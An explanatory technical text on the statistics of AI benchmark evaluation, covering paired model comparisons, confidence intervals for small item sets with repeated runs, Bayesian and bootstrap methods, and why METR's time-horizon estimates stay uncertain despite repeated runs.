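In Wang's results for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, two models had to differ by about 12 points for the unpaired method to detect the difference. Pairing the results and averaging over many answers lowered this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. By the rule of thumb, pairing alone would lower it only to about 8.5 points, so most of the improvement probably came from averaging.

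Another example uses SWE-bench Verified scores from training. Wang measures the strength of evidence with a *z-score*, the gap divided by its standard error, which must exceed 1.96 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Averaging over five consecutive *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training, raised the z-score from 1.7 to 3.5. If the gap stayed the same, averaging five independent results could multiply the z-score by at most √5, or about 2.2. The actual factor was about 2.1, which suggests that nearly all the error in the single comparison was noise that averaging removes. However, the checkpoints are slightly different models, so their average describes a stretch of training and is only indirect evidence about repeated runs of one model.

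A pilot that estimates ω² must subtract run noise in the same way as a pilot for σ_b². The subtraction matters more for ω², because the leftover noise can be larger than ω². Using five answers per question from MATH500, Wang found that the uncorrected estimate was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. More questions don't help, because every question adds the same bias.

### Why repetition looked nearly useless before

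On LeetCode, Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's interval by only 14%. This is compatible with Wang's advice to average over many answers, because that advice concerns the difference between two models, not one model's score. Wang's Beta model covers both cases. For a single model, it makes σ_b² and μ_w equal, so repetition can at most halve the variance, which narrows the interval by 29%. When two models have identical success probabilities on every question, ω² is zero and repetition can narrow the interval for their difference without limit.

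Zhou and colleagues also compared neighboring models on the same LeetCode problems, so their results can be used to check this on real models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7.1 points above Claude Haiku 4.5 and came out ahead in 97.9% of their resampled data sets, which implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for the gap. Removing the run noise leaves an ω² of roughly 0.08 and a correlation of about 0.8 between the two models' success probabilities. The variance ceiling is about 2.2 for the gap, compared with 1.37 and 1.14 for the two models' individual scores. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for the gap by about 32%, but the intervals for the individual scores by only 15% and 6%.

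Repetition helped more when two models took the same items, even on LeetCode, though the difference was smaller than Wang's results would suggest. The temperature of 0.3 is probably part of the reason, since Wang found that run noise dominates mainly at higher temperatures.

Zhou and colleagues compared models on the same problems, with five runs per problem, and still couldn't separate 12 neighboring pairs in the ranking. If ω² is about 0.08 for those pairs too, a gap on 99 problems would have to exceed about 5.7 points to be significant, even with unlimited runs. The largest gap among the 12 pairs was 5.5 points, so separating those models would take more problems.

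### Pairs that differ in what they find hard

Two checkpoints from one training run are likely to fail on the same items. Models from different developers may not, in which case less of the variation in item difficulty cancels when their scores are compared. In 2024, Anthropic reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular benchmarks. These figures can't be used directly in the table above, because run noise lowers the correlation between observed results. In the invented example, success probabilities that correlate at 0.95 would produce single-run results that correlate at 0.57.

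Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured how much pairing helped for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. For the median pair, it reduced the number of questions needed to detect a gap of the observed size by a factor of 2.15, but the factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39. Eleven of the 40 gaps were still too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the benefit for each pair rather than assume that a figure from similar models applies.

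Differences between subjects also limit the cancellation. If one model is better at law and the other at physics, questions in the same subject push the gap between them in the same direction. Kotawala examined neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. When the questions were treated as unrelated, the benchmark was too small to resolve 4 of the 9 gaps. Allowing for related results within subjects raised this to 6, and two of the pairs would have needed more than three times as many questions. Wang's study doesn't make this correction, so its estimates of paired data noise may be too low on benchmarks with related questions.

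Wang notes other exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near chance behave more like independent guessers. A software agent that chose its answer with a deterministic filter produced outlying results on SWE-bench Verified. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the findings may not apply to evaluations that grade style or harmful behavior.

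### A lead on leaked questions

Wang uses leaked questions to show that a stable lead on fixed items may not hold on other items. A model that has seen some of a benchmark's questions in training may beat the other model on those questions in every run, so more runs only make the lead look more certain.

Suppose two models are otherwise equally good, but the first has seen 3 of the 100 questions and always passes them, while the second passes each of those three half the time. The first model's expected lead is 1.5 points. With 100 runs per question and a μ_w of about 0.10 for each model, run noise gives the gap a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the lead is more than three standard errors from zero. That result is correct for these 100 questions, but including ω² raises the standard error to about 1 point, and the lead is no longer significant.

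But the paired test can't detect every leak. If the model had seen ten questions, its lead would be 5 points with a standard error of 1.6, which would be statistically significant for new questions too. Ten leaked questions are statistically indistinguishable from real superiority on a tenth of all questions. An evaluator can only distinguish the two with questions that neither model could have seen.

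This is why Wang objects to confidence intervals that account only for prediction noise, and cites Terminal-Bench's as an example. Kotawala makes a similar distinction, but adds that the gap between two models on exactly the benchmark's items is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. That is true only of the gap in expected scores, which the evaluator still has to estimate from a limited number of runs.

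### What an average can hide

Wang recommends averaging over repeated answers for most controlled experiments on how to build or train a model, but warns that this standard is unusual and unavailable when testing people. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly, and model B has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the gap has a standard error of 7 points, which is too large to tell the models apart. With enough answers per question, B's lead becomes statistically significant. If each model instead takes a majority vote over many answers, both get every question right, because the correct answer is always the more likely one. All three results are valid, but the statistical significance of B's lead does not establish that a 1-point advantage matters.

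The model with the higher average can be the worse choice. Suppose A has a 10% chance on every question, while B always succeeds on half of the questions and always fails on the rest, so B averages 50% and A averages 10%. If a user can check answers reliably, as with formal proofs, and can make many attempts, A will eventually solve every question, while B will still solve only half. For such uses, the chance of at least one success in many attempts (pass@k with a large k) is a better measure than the average. Wang warns that training after the initial stage can raise a model's average accuracy at the expense of this measure, by reducing the variety of its answers.

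### Claims that a paired result can support

Paired comparison suits claims such as "this checkpoint beats that one on this kind of item". To support such a claim, the evaluator needs a gap that is large compared with a standard error that includes ω², and enough items to estimate ω² properly. If the checkpoints are alike, repeating each item can then reduce that standard error substantially.

On SWE-bench Verified, the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point gain depends on whether the claim is about the fixed tasks or about new tasks of the same kind. For the fixed tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine runs, and the average variances estimated earlier give about eight. For new tasks, the same calculation gives about 12 runs if the two agents' success probabilities correlate at 0.95. If they correlate at 0.8, no number of runs on 500 tasks would be enough.

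Giving two models the same items can measure the gap between them more precisely than either model's accuracy. The difficulty of the items affects both scores but cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so an evaluator can be confident that B is 3 points better than A while knowing B's accuracy only to within 10 points. A lead on short Python problems also doesn't show which model would be better at week-long projects, where the models may differ in other ways.

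Researchers who want to credit a training method with an improvement need several training runs of each method, however many times they test each checkpoint. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that pairing compares two particular systems and does not show whether the methods behind them would differ if someone built the systems again. Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. On one benchmark, nq, these pairs produced more significant differences than chance in the choice of questions would explain. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, they produced fewer.

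*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares coding agents on a single task, with 52 runs per pairing and a continuous measure of the finished work. This design can measure differences on that task precisely, including differences in consistency that a pass/fail score would miss. But ω² is a variance across items and can't be estimated from one item, so no number of runs on that task can show whether the same agent would lead on a second one.

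## How should uncertainty be reported when there are only a few items?

Suppose an evaluator has only eight items and runs each one 25 times. The model passes them 25, 25, 24, 12, 3, 0, 0 and 0 times, for a score of 89 out of 200, or 44.5%. Real agents often produce results like these. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran several models ten times per task on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI assistants, and found that on most tasks a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt.

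### Three intervals from the same 200 runs

The *fixed-set interval* describes benchmark accuracy and includes only run-to-run noise. The average of p(1 − p) over the eight items, μ_w, is 0.051 after a small correction for estimating each p from 25 runs. The standard error is √(0.051/200), or 1.6 points, and the 95% interval is ±3 points, from 41% to 48%.

The *pooled binomial interval* treats the 200 runs as 200 independent results. Its standard error is √(0.445 × 0.555/200), or 3.5 points, so the interval is ±7 points, from 38% to 51%.

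The *item-level t interval* treats the eight pass rates (100%, 100%, 96%, 48%, 12%, 0%, 0% and 0%) as the data. Their standard deviation is 47.5 points, so the standard error of their average is 47.5/√8, or 16.8 points. Because eight values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the method multiplies the standard error by 2.36 instead of 1.96. The resulting interval for generalized accuracy is ±40 points, from 5% to 84%.

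The pooled interval is more than twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. For new items it is far too narrow, because the design effect here is about 20, so the 200 runs give only about as much information as ten independent results.

The choice of interval can change a decision. Suppose a safety policy takes effect once a model's accuracy exceeds 25%. The model is clearly above that level on these eight items, but the t interval for its accuracy on new items of the same kind extends down to 5%. More runs on the same items would hardly help, because even unlimited runs would only narrow the interval from ±39.7 to ±39.6 points. A single run per item would have given about ±44, so the other 192 attempts reduced the margin by only about four points.

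Both valid intervals need a small adjustment. The fixed-set interval is too narrow because its formula assumes no run-to-run noise on the five items with perfect or zero scores, although a model that passes 25 runs in a row could still fail the 26th. Allowing for that noise widens the interval from ±3.1 to about ±3.7 points. The t interval is too wide because it allows for a true spread much larger than the observed one, but pass rates can't have a standard deviation above 50 points. The standard error for eight items therefore can't exceed 17.7 points, and even the worst case gives only ±35 points.

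### How badly the usual formula does on small benchmarks

The formula with 1.96 standard errors relies on the *central limit theorem*, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the formula works with few results by measuring each method's *coverage*, the share of its intervals that contain the true value.

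The paper's simplest simulation used one run per item. It drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each accuracy, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often with fewer items.

Perfect and zero scores explain much of this low coverage. They make the usual standard error zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and misses the true value. When true accuracies are spread evenly, every number of passes from 0 to N is equally likely, so a perfect or zero score has probability 2/(N + 1). That alone limits coverage to 50% with three items and 82% with ten. With 100 items, it accounts for most of the 2.5-point shortfall in coverage.

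Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for items run once each. The *Wilson score interval* contains every true accuracy under which the observed score would not be surprising. With an observed score p and z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

The other is a *Bayesian credible interval*. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and updates it to a *posterior*. If the prior treats every accuracy as equally plausible and the model passes S of N items, the posterior is a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the 95% credible interval.

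For 7 passes out of 8, the usual formula gives an impossible interval of 65% to 110%. The Wilson interval is 53% to 98%, and the Bayesian one is 52% to 97%. The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, often described as exact, guarantees at least 95% coverage. It is 47% to 99.7% here, and Bowyer and colleagues consider the method wider than necessary.

### Intervals for repeated runs

These formulas all assume independent results, so none of them should be applied to the 200 pooled runs. One rough solution is to use the Wilson formula with the average score and N = 8, as if each item had given one result. For the eight-item data, this gives an interval of 18% to 75%.

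Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for related questions, can also be used here by treating each item as a cluster of runs. They give an interval of ±31 points, from 14% to 75%. But this method relies on the central limit theorem too, and needs many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals on small data sets contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

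The only method they tested that had the right coverage at every size was a Bayesian model of the clusters. Applied to items and runs, it has four parts:

- The generalized accuracy θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
- A number d, with a Gamma(1, 1) prior, controls how alike the items are.
- Each item's success probability p_i comes from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution.
- The number of passes on item i is binomial, with 25 runs and probability p_i.

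As d increases, the items' success rates go from mostly near 0 or 1 to all near θ. The intraclass correlation in this model is 1/(1 + d). To fit the model, the computer draws thousands of pairs of θ and d from the priors, weights each pair by how well it predicts the data, and calculates the interval from the weighted values.

For the eight items, the 95% credible interval is about 20% to 71%. It is narrower than the t interval mainly because the model restricts success probabilities to between 0 and 1. The posterior probability that generalized accuracy is above 25% is about 94%, which directly answers the policy question.

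The simulations favored this model somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the distributions it assumes. Coverage stayed close to ideal when the true accuracies followed a different distribution, but those checks varied θ and not the distribution of d, which matters most when there are few items. The Gamma(1, 1) prior puts 90% of its weight on intraclass correlations between 0.25 and 0.95. This range happens to cover the values measured in current evaluations, roughly 0.35 to 0.95, so the prior is a reasonable default for now.

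### Why the bootstrap fails with few items

The *bootstrap* replaces formulas with simulation. The computer draws a new data set from the observed one with replacement, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the score, repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the scores. In the *two-level bootstrap*, the computer draws eight items with replacement from the original eight, then draws 25 runs with replacement from the 25 runs of each item drawn.

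For the eight items, this gives an interval of about 14% to 75%. The *cluster bootstrap*, which leaves out the second level and keeps each item's runs together, gives almost the same interval because nearly all the variation is between items.

Both versions of the bootstrap give intervals that are too narrow when there are few items. The bootstrap measures the observed items' spread around their own average, which is smaller than their spread around the population average. This makes the standard error 6% too small with eight items and 29% too small with two. The bootstrap also lacks the t interval's larger multiplier for small samples, which is 2.36 for eight items and 12.7 for two. Resampling also cannot produce a kind of item that the evaluator never drew.

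Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the consequences on real results. The groups were sources with several problems each, such as code repositories in SWE-bench Verified, rather than items with repeated runs, but the statistical structure is the same. Every simulated evaluation used 40 tasks, and the cluster bootstrap resampled whole repositories.

| Repositories × tasks | Coverage of 95% bootstrap intervals |
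|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 91% |
| 4 × 10 | 82% |
| 2 × 20 | 53% |
| 1 × 40 | 0% |

With only one repository to resample, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has zero width. The result was similar for mathematics problems built from templates, where interval coverage was 97% with 50 templates but only 85% with ten.

With many items, resampling runs as well as items makes the intervals too wide. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) simulated a classifier with 200 inputs and five runs of each. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole inputs, had 95.2% coverage. The two-level bootstrap, which also resamples the runs within each input, had 98.9% coverage, with intervals about 30% wider. Each input's average already contains run-to-run noise, and resampling the runs adds that noise a second time. The simulated inputs hardly differed in difficulty,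 with an intraclass correlation of about 0.025, so the effect would be smaller on most AI benchmarks. Evaluators with hundreds of items can safely resample whole items without also resampling their runs.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, after simulations in which most versions were overconfident. Arawjo's evalstats package uses the Wilson interval for pass/fail results and reports no statistics below 15 items. That cutoff is a judgment call, but an evaluator with eight items would get no interval from the package, however many times each item was run.

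### How the prior fills in for missing items

The Bayesian cluster model is a simple case of a *hierarchical model*, which estimates each group's result together with the spread between groups. *HiBayES*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a framework and software package for such models. It uses *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average, more strongly when the group has less data.

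HiBayES works with *logits*, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turn probabilities into numbers without limits. A simplified version for the eight items would be

logit(p_i) = μ + σz_i

Here μ is the logit of a typical item, z_i follows a standard bell curve, and σ is the spread between items. The analyst must choose a prior for σ. Luettgau and colleagues use half-normal priors, the positive half of a bell curve centered on zero. For example, they use a scale of 0.1 for the spread between subject areas and 0.5 for the spread between GAIA tasks. A scale of 0.1 means a 95% chance that σ is below about 0.2. If the success probability is 50% on a typical item, it is 55% on an item 0.2 logits easier.

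When a single item has been run so often that its success probability is known to be 50%, the average over all such items lies between about 45% and 55% if σ is 0.1, but between about 16% and 84% if σ is 1. One item contains no information about σ, so the choice between these ranges depends entirely on the prior, and more runs of that item cannot correct a bad prior.

Eight items give only a little information about σ. Any σ from about 5 to 10 fits the results above almost equally well. The next table gives approximate intervals for generalized accuracy under three priors for σ, with no prior preference about μ.

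| Scale of the prior on σ | Most plausible σ afterward | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.6 | 31% to 56% |
| 0.5 | about 1.8 | 21% to 67% |
| 1 | about 2.9 | 20% to 70% |

The first interval is only half as wide as the third, although both use the same data. It is also a bad answer because its prior implies that items have nearly equal success probabilities, yet the model passed two items every time and failed three every time. The other two intervals are similar because most items' success probabilities are already close to 0% or 100% at those values of σ, so a larger spread changes them little.

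Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by noting that the analyst states them openly, so others can criticize them. They also recommend *prior predictive checks*, which means simulating data from the priors to see whether it looks realistic. Data simulated from the first prior would almost never include both perfect and zero scores over 25 runs, so this check would have caught the problem. Bowyer and colleagues are more wary of priors that express particular beliefs about a model, because the choice of prior can be arbitrary and bias the result.

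*HiBayES* describes its models as giving stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points. Partial pooling does stabilize estimates for individual groups, but a stable estimate can still depend on the prior. In one of the paper's examples, which has many answers but only two groups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average across all answers would be about 78%, because most questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two areas, with an interval that spanned both. The large number of answers made the score in each area precise, but data from only two areas couldn't show how Claude would do in a third.

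Earlier data are a better way to get the missing information. Qiu used other results to estimate the variance between sources, then widened the ordinary intervals to account for it. On SWE-bench Verified, results from ten randomly chosen earlier systems were enough to bring coverage back to 94% or 95%, even with a single repository. The correction worked less well for pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. On the mathematics problems, coverage for pass@16 was only 76% with ten templates.

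The same approach works for items. If the eight items resembled LeetCode problems, the evaluator could borrow the median σ_b² of 0.18 that Zhou and colleagues measured, which gives ±30 points. The SWE-bench Verified value of about 0.10 would give ±22 points. Since σ_b² depends on the model as well as the items, the evaluator has to argue that the borrowed value applies, but a borrowed value is still easier to defend than one chosen for convenience.

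### NIST's mixed models

In NIST's publication AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues apply a related method, *generalized linear mixed models*, to larger benchmarks. They tested 22 AI models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). In a common form of the method, the logit of the probability of success is the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The difficulties follow a bell curve, and the analysis estimates its spread from the data.

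One comparison on GPQA-Diamond covered three kinds of interval. The *simple average* method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The *regression-free* method uses averages over repeated runs and needs no model of difficulty. The third method uses the mixed model.

| Target | Simple average | Regression-free | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Too wide | Valid and narrower | Not shown |
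| Generalized accuracy | Valid but widest | Valid and narrower | Narrowest |

All the methods gave similar accuracy estimates. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average method gives intervals that are too wide because it includes differences between questions, as the pooled interval does for the eight items.

The mixed model's extra precision depends on assumptions. In the common form, an analyst assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve on the logit scale and that a question that is hard for one model is similarly hard for the others. Real results can violate the first assumption. In the GAIA data, where most tasks had success rates of 0 or 1, Luettgau and colleagues found that a *beta-binomial* model, which lets success probabilities vary more, fitted better than an ordinary binomial one. Keller and colleagues note that there are some ways to check a mixed model's assumptions, and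 that these checks can reveal problems with a benchmark's design. An analyst can run the checks on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, but eight items are too few to show whether difficulties follow a bell curve. Arawjo reports that Keller and colleagues say very small benchmarks limit every non-Bayesian method.

Mixed models also estimate the variance components, which a score and its interval don't show. NIST's contrast between the logic and table questions in BIG-Bench Hard comes from these estimates. Extra runs would therefore narrow the interval for generalized accuracy more on the logic task than on the table task, where new questions would help more.

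### What to state alongside the score

Published error bars often come without a clear explanation of what they measure. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that AI companies usually plot one standard error on either side of the score, which covers the true value only about 68% of the time, and often don't label the bars. Anthropic labeled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo points out that readers can't tell from this whether the bars show a standard error or a confidence interval. It is also unclear which accuracy the bars refer to. If the label means that Anthropic resampled runs and kept the problems fixed, the bars describe only accuracy on the benchmark itself. For the eight items, a 95% interval computed this way would extend 3 points on either side, compared with about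 31 if the bootstrap also resampled items.

A report on a small evaluation can avoid this confusion with a few lines. The table shows those lines for the eight items.

| What to state | For the eight items |
|---|---|
| Number of items, N | 8 |
| Runs per item, R | 25 |
| Passes on each item | 25, 25, 24, 12, 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Variance components | μ_w = 0.051, σ_b² = 0.224 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 44.5%, 95% interval 41% to 48% |
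| Generalized accuracy | 95% credible interval 20% to 71% |
| Method for generalized accuracy | Bayesian cluster model, Gamma(1, 1) prior on d |

The value of σ_b² is the variance of the eight pass rates, 0.226, minus the run-to-run noise of 0.051/25. The two components add up to 0.275, but the total variance of pass/fail results can't exceed 0.25, which shows how rough an estimate from eight items is. An evaluator who makes no claim about other items can leave out the last two rows, but should then say that the score applies only to these eight.

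The number of passes on each item is the most useful line, because a reader can calculate everything else from it, including the interval under a different prior. These counts also show that the model almost always passes three items, almost always fails four, and has a pass rate near the 44.5% average on only one.

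## Why do repeated runs do little to narrow METR's time-horizon estimates?

Recent time-horizon estimates from METR, a research nonprofit, have very wide intervals. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR runs each task several times, so luck in individual runs explains only a small part of that range. Most of it comes from the tasks, especially from how few long ones there are.

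### From pass rates to hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

METR starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it hires to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an estimate, usually from an expert.

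A model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its results. For a task of length t, the curve gives a success probability of

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula comes from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of an item's difficulty.

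The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which it says would require many more tasks.

### What METR's interval covers

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a suite of 228 tasks in January 2026. It consists of 66 very short tasks, 157 from a collection called HCAST and five from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. The shortest task takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR describes its current practice as six attempts per task.

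The fit uses each task's pass rate, so extra runs make that rate more precise but don't give the task more weight. METR also divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four tasks that are each the only one in their family.

METR computes the interval by adding a third level to the two-level bootstrap. It resamples families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to every resample. Because the families and tasks change each time, the interval shows how much the estimated time horizon might change with a new set of tasks of the same kind, just as an interval for generalized accuracy does for accuracy.

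Barry says the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions. GPT-5 is typical, with a horizon of 214 minutes on the 1.1 suite and an interval from 117 to 480 minutes.

### Tasks of the same length can be easy or hard

Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If length determined difficulty, a model would pass all two-hour tasks at about the same rate, and an extra run would be nearly as useful as an extra task.

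If GPT-5 passes the mixed tasks half the time, the average within-task variance (μ_w) is about 0.08, the between-task variance (σ_b²) is about 0.17, and the intraclass correlation is two thirds. Compared with one run per task, unlimited runs could cut the variance of GPT-5's average score on these tasks by at most a third, and six runs per task achieve five sixths of that reduction.

Small errors in the pass rate cause large errors in the estimated time horizon. The pass rate p falls by β/4 per unit of ln t, where t is task length, at the point where the curve crosses 50%. An error of δ in the pass rate therefore shifts ln h, the log of the horizon, by about 4δ/β. With a β of 0.6, an error of 10 percentage points roughly doubles or halves the horizon.

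The next table combines these figures in an invented example. The example assumes that the horizon depends only on unrelated tasks of about that length, that the variances are those just calculated for GPT-5, and that β is known to be 0.6. The last column shows how far the 95% interval extends on each side of the estimate.

| Design | Total runs | 95% interval: multiply or divide by |
|---|---|---|
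| 40 tasks × 1 run | 40 | 2.8 |
| 40 tasks × 6 runs | 240 | 2.4 |
| 40 tasks × unlimited runs | – | 2.3 |
| 80 tasks × 1 run | 80 | 2.1 |
| 80 tasks × 6 runs | 480 | 1.9 |

Eighty tasks with one run each give a narrower interval than 40 tasks with any number of runs. METR's actual fit also uses much shorter and much longer tasks, so these numbers are only a guide to the size of the effect.

The same pattern holds in the rest of METR's data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. For 83% of model-task pairs, all runs had the same result. If runs were independent and their chance of success followed the kind of curve METR fits, the figure would be about 60%.

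Nguyen and Fithian built a statistical model to account for this. Each task has a difficulty that is the same for all AI models and depends on the task's length, its family and a random component. An AI model may be unusually good or bad at a particular task, so its success probability varies around the value expected from that difficulty. Its runs on the same task therefore have a correlation ρ, even after allowing for the task's difficulty and the AI model's general ability.

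By the design effect formula, R runs then count as roughly R/(1 + (R − 1)ρ) independent results. If ρ were 0.5, eight runs would count as about 1.8 results, and no number of runs would count as more than two. The analysis therefore treats most of the runs as redundant when a model attempts the same task many times.

### What happened when METR reran the tasks

METR has come close to testing this directly. When it introduced the 1.1 suite, it also switched from its own evaluation software to Inspect, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute. It ran three models on the new suite under both systems, so the tasks stayed the same while the runs and the software changed.

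The estimate for OpenAI's o3 was 116 minutes under the old software and 119 under the new, although its interval under the new software was 73 to 201 minutes. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 56 minutes to 57, and GPT-4o's fell from 6 to 5.

Reruns of the older, 170-task suite agreed less closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 minutes to 164, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. The change of software probably caused part of the difference, since GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old system. Every new estimate was still well inside the old interval. METR notes that its bootstrap intervals overstate how much an estimate would change if METR only reran the same tasks.

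Changing the tasks moved the estimates more than repeating the runs did. To make the 1.1 suite, METR added 73 tasks to the old suite, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to noise in the runs. Since reruns of the 1.1 suite barely moved the estimates, the tasks probably account for most of the change.

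Running each task six or eight times is still not wasteful, because METR can quickly add runs, but not tasks, when a new model comes out. METR says that the roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation should in theory take only about a day, whereas a new task needs someone to design it and several professionals to spend hours on it.

### How five tasks moved an estimate by hours

About 15% of the tasks in the 1.1 suite are public, so developers could have trained models on them, deliberately or not. Barry recalculated the horizons without these tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by at most 5% to 10%, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

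Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6's predecessor, Opus 4.5, passed one of the five RE-Bench tasks every time and the other four in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs. Opus 4.6 passed those four in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of runs. These improvements are large and consistent, and more runs would only confirm them.

Leaked answers could explain the high scores, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry considers the scores legitimate. The RE-Bench tasks involve making something faster or better, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at this. Such work has real uses, and participants in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) spent their time speeding up a script for training a model.

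Whether 7 hours or 12 is the better figure therefore depends on how much optimization work a set of software tasks should contain, which METR has to decide when it chooses the tasks. The five tasks are only about 2% of the suite, but they strongly affect the estimate because few other tasks are long enough to show where Opus 4.6 starts to fail.

### The criticism that progress in 2025 rested on 14 tasks

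In *how to game the metr plot*, shash42 (2025) made a similar objection to the 2025 results. The leading models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

With GPT-5's variances, the average pass rate on 14 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, even after unlimited runs. If METR had used only those tasks, its interval would have stretched from about a quarter of the estimate to about four times the estimate. The real intervals are narrower because the curve also uses shorter and longer tasks. A model that passes nearly every 30-minute task and fails nearly every 10-hour task must have a horizon between the two, but exactly where the curve crosses 50% then depends partly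 on its assumed shape.

A reader who replied to shash42 accepted that individual measurements are noisy and easy to game, but argued that the case for exponential progress also rests on the six years of results before 2025 and on similar trends in other data sets. The reader defends the trend well but concedes most of the criticism of any single model's horizon.

Another defense is that the models all attempt the same tasks, so they share much of their error, and most of that shared error cancels when an evaluator compares two of them. METR runs the bootstrap for each model separately, so its published intervals don't reflect this cancellation. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap even when the data clearly show that one model is better.

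Comparisons between models are more reliable than the horizons themselves, but they also depend on the tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times as long on the 1.1 suite. With the public tasks included, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.4 times the roughly five hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.5. Without them, it is about 1.4 times as long, assuming that the figure for Opus 4.5 stays near five hours.

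METR's 1.1 suite, which came out a month after shash42's post, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The 14 tasks that shash42 had criticized were a different set.

The new tasks made the estimates more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

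### Errors that the interval leaves out

METR's bootstrap resamples the task families, tasks and runs, but it keeps the shape of the curve and the human times fixed. Errors in either can move a horizon without widening its interval, and more runs don't reduce those errors.

The shape of the curve can make a model's estimated horizon fall when its results improve. When Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Barry also tried several other reasonable ways of fitting the data, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

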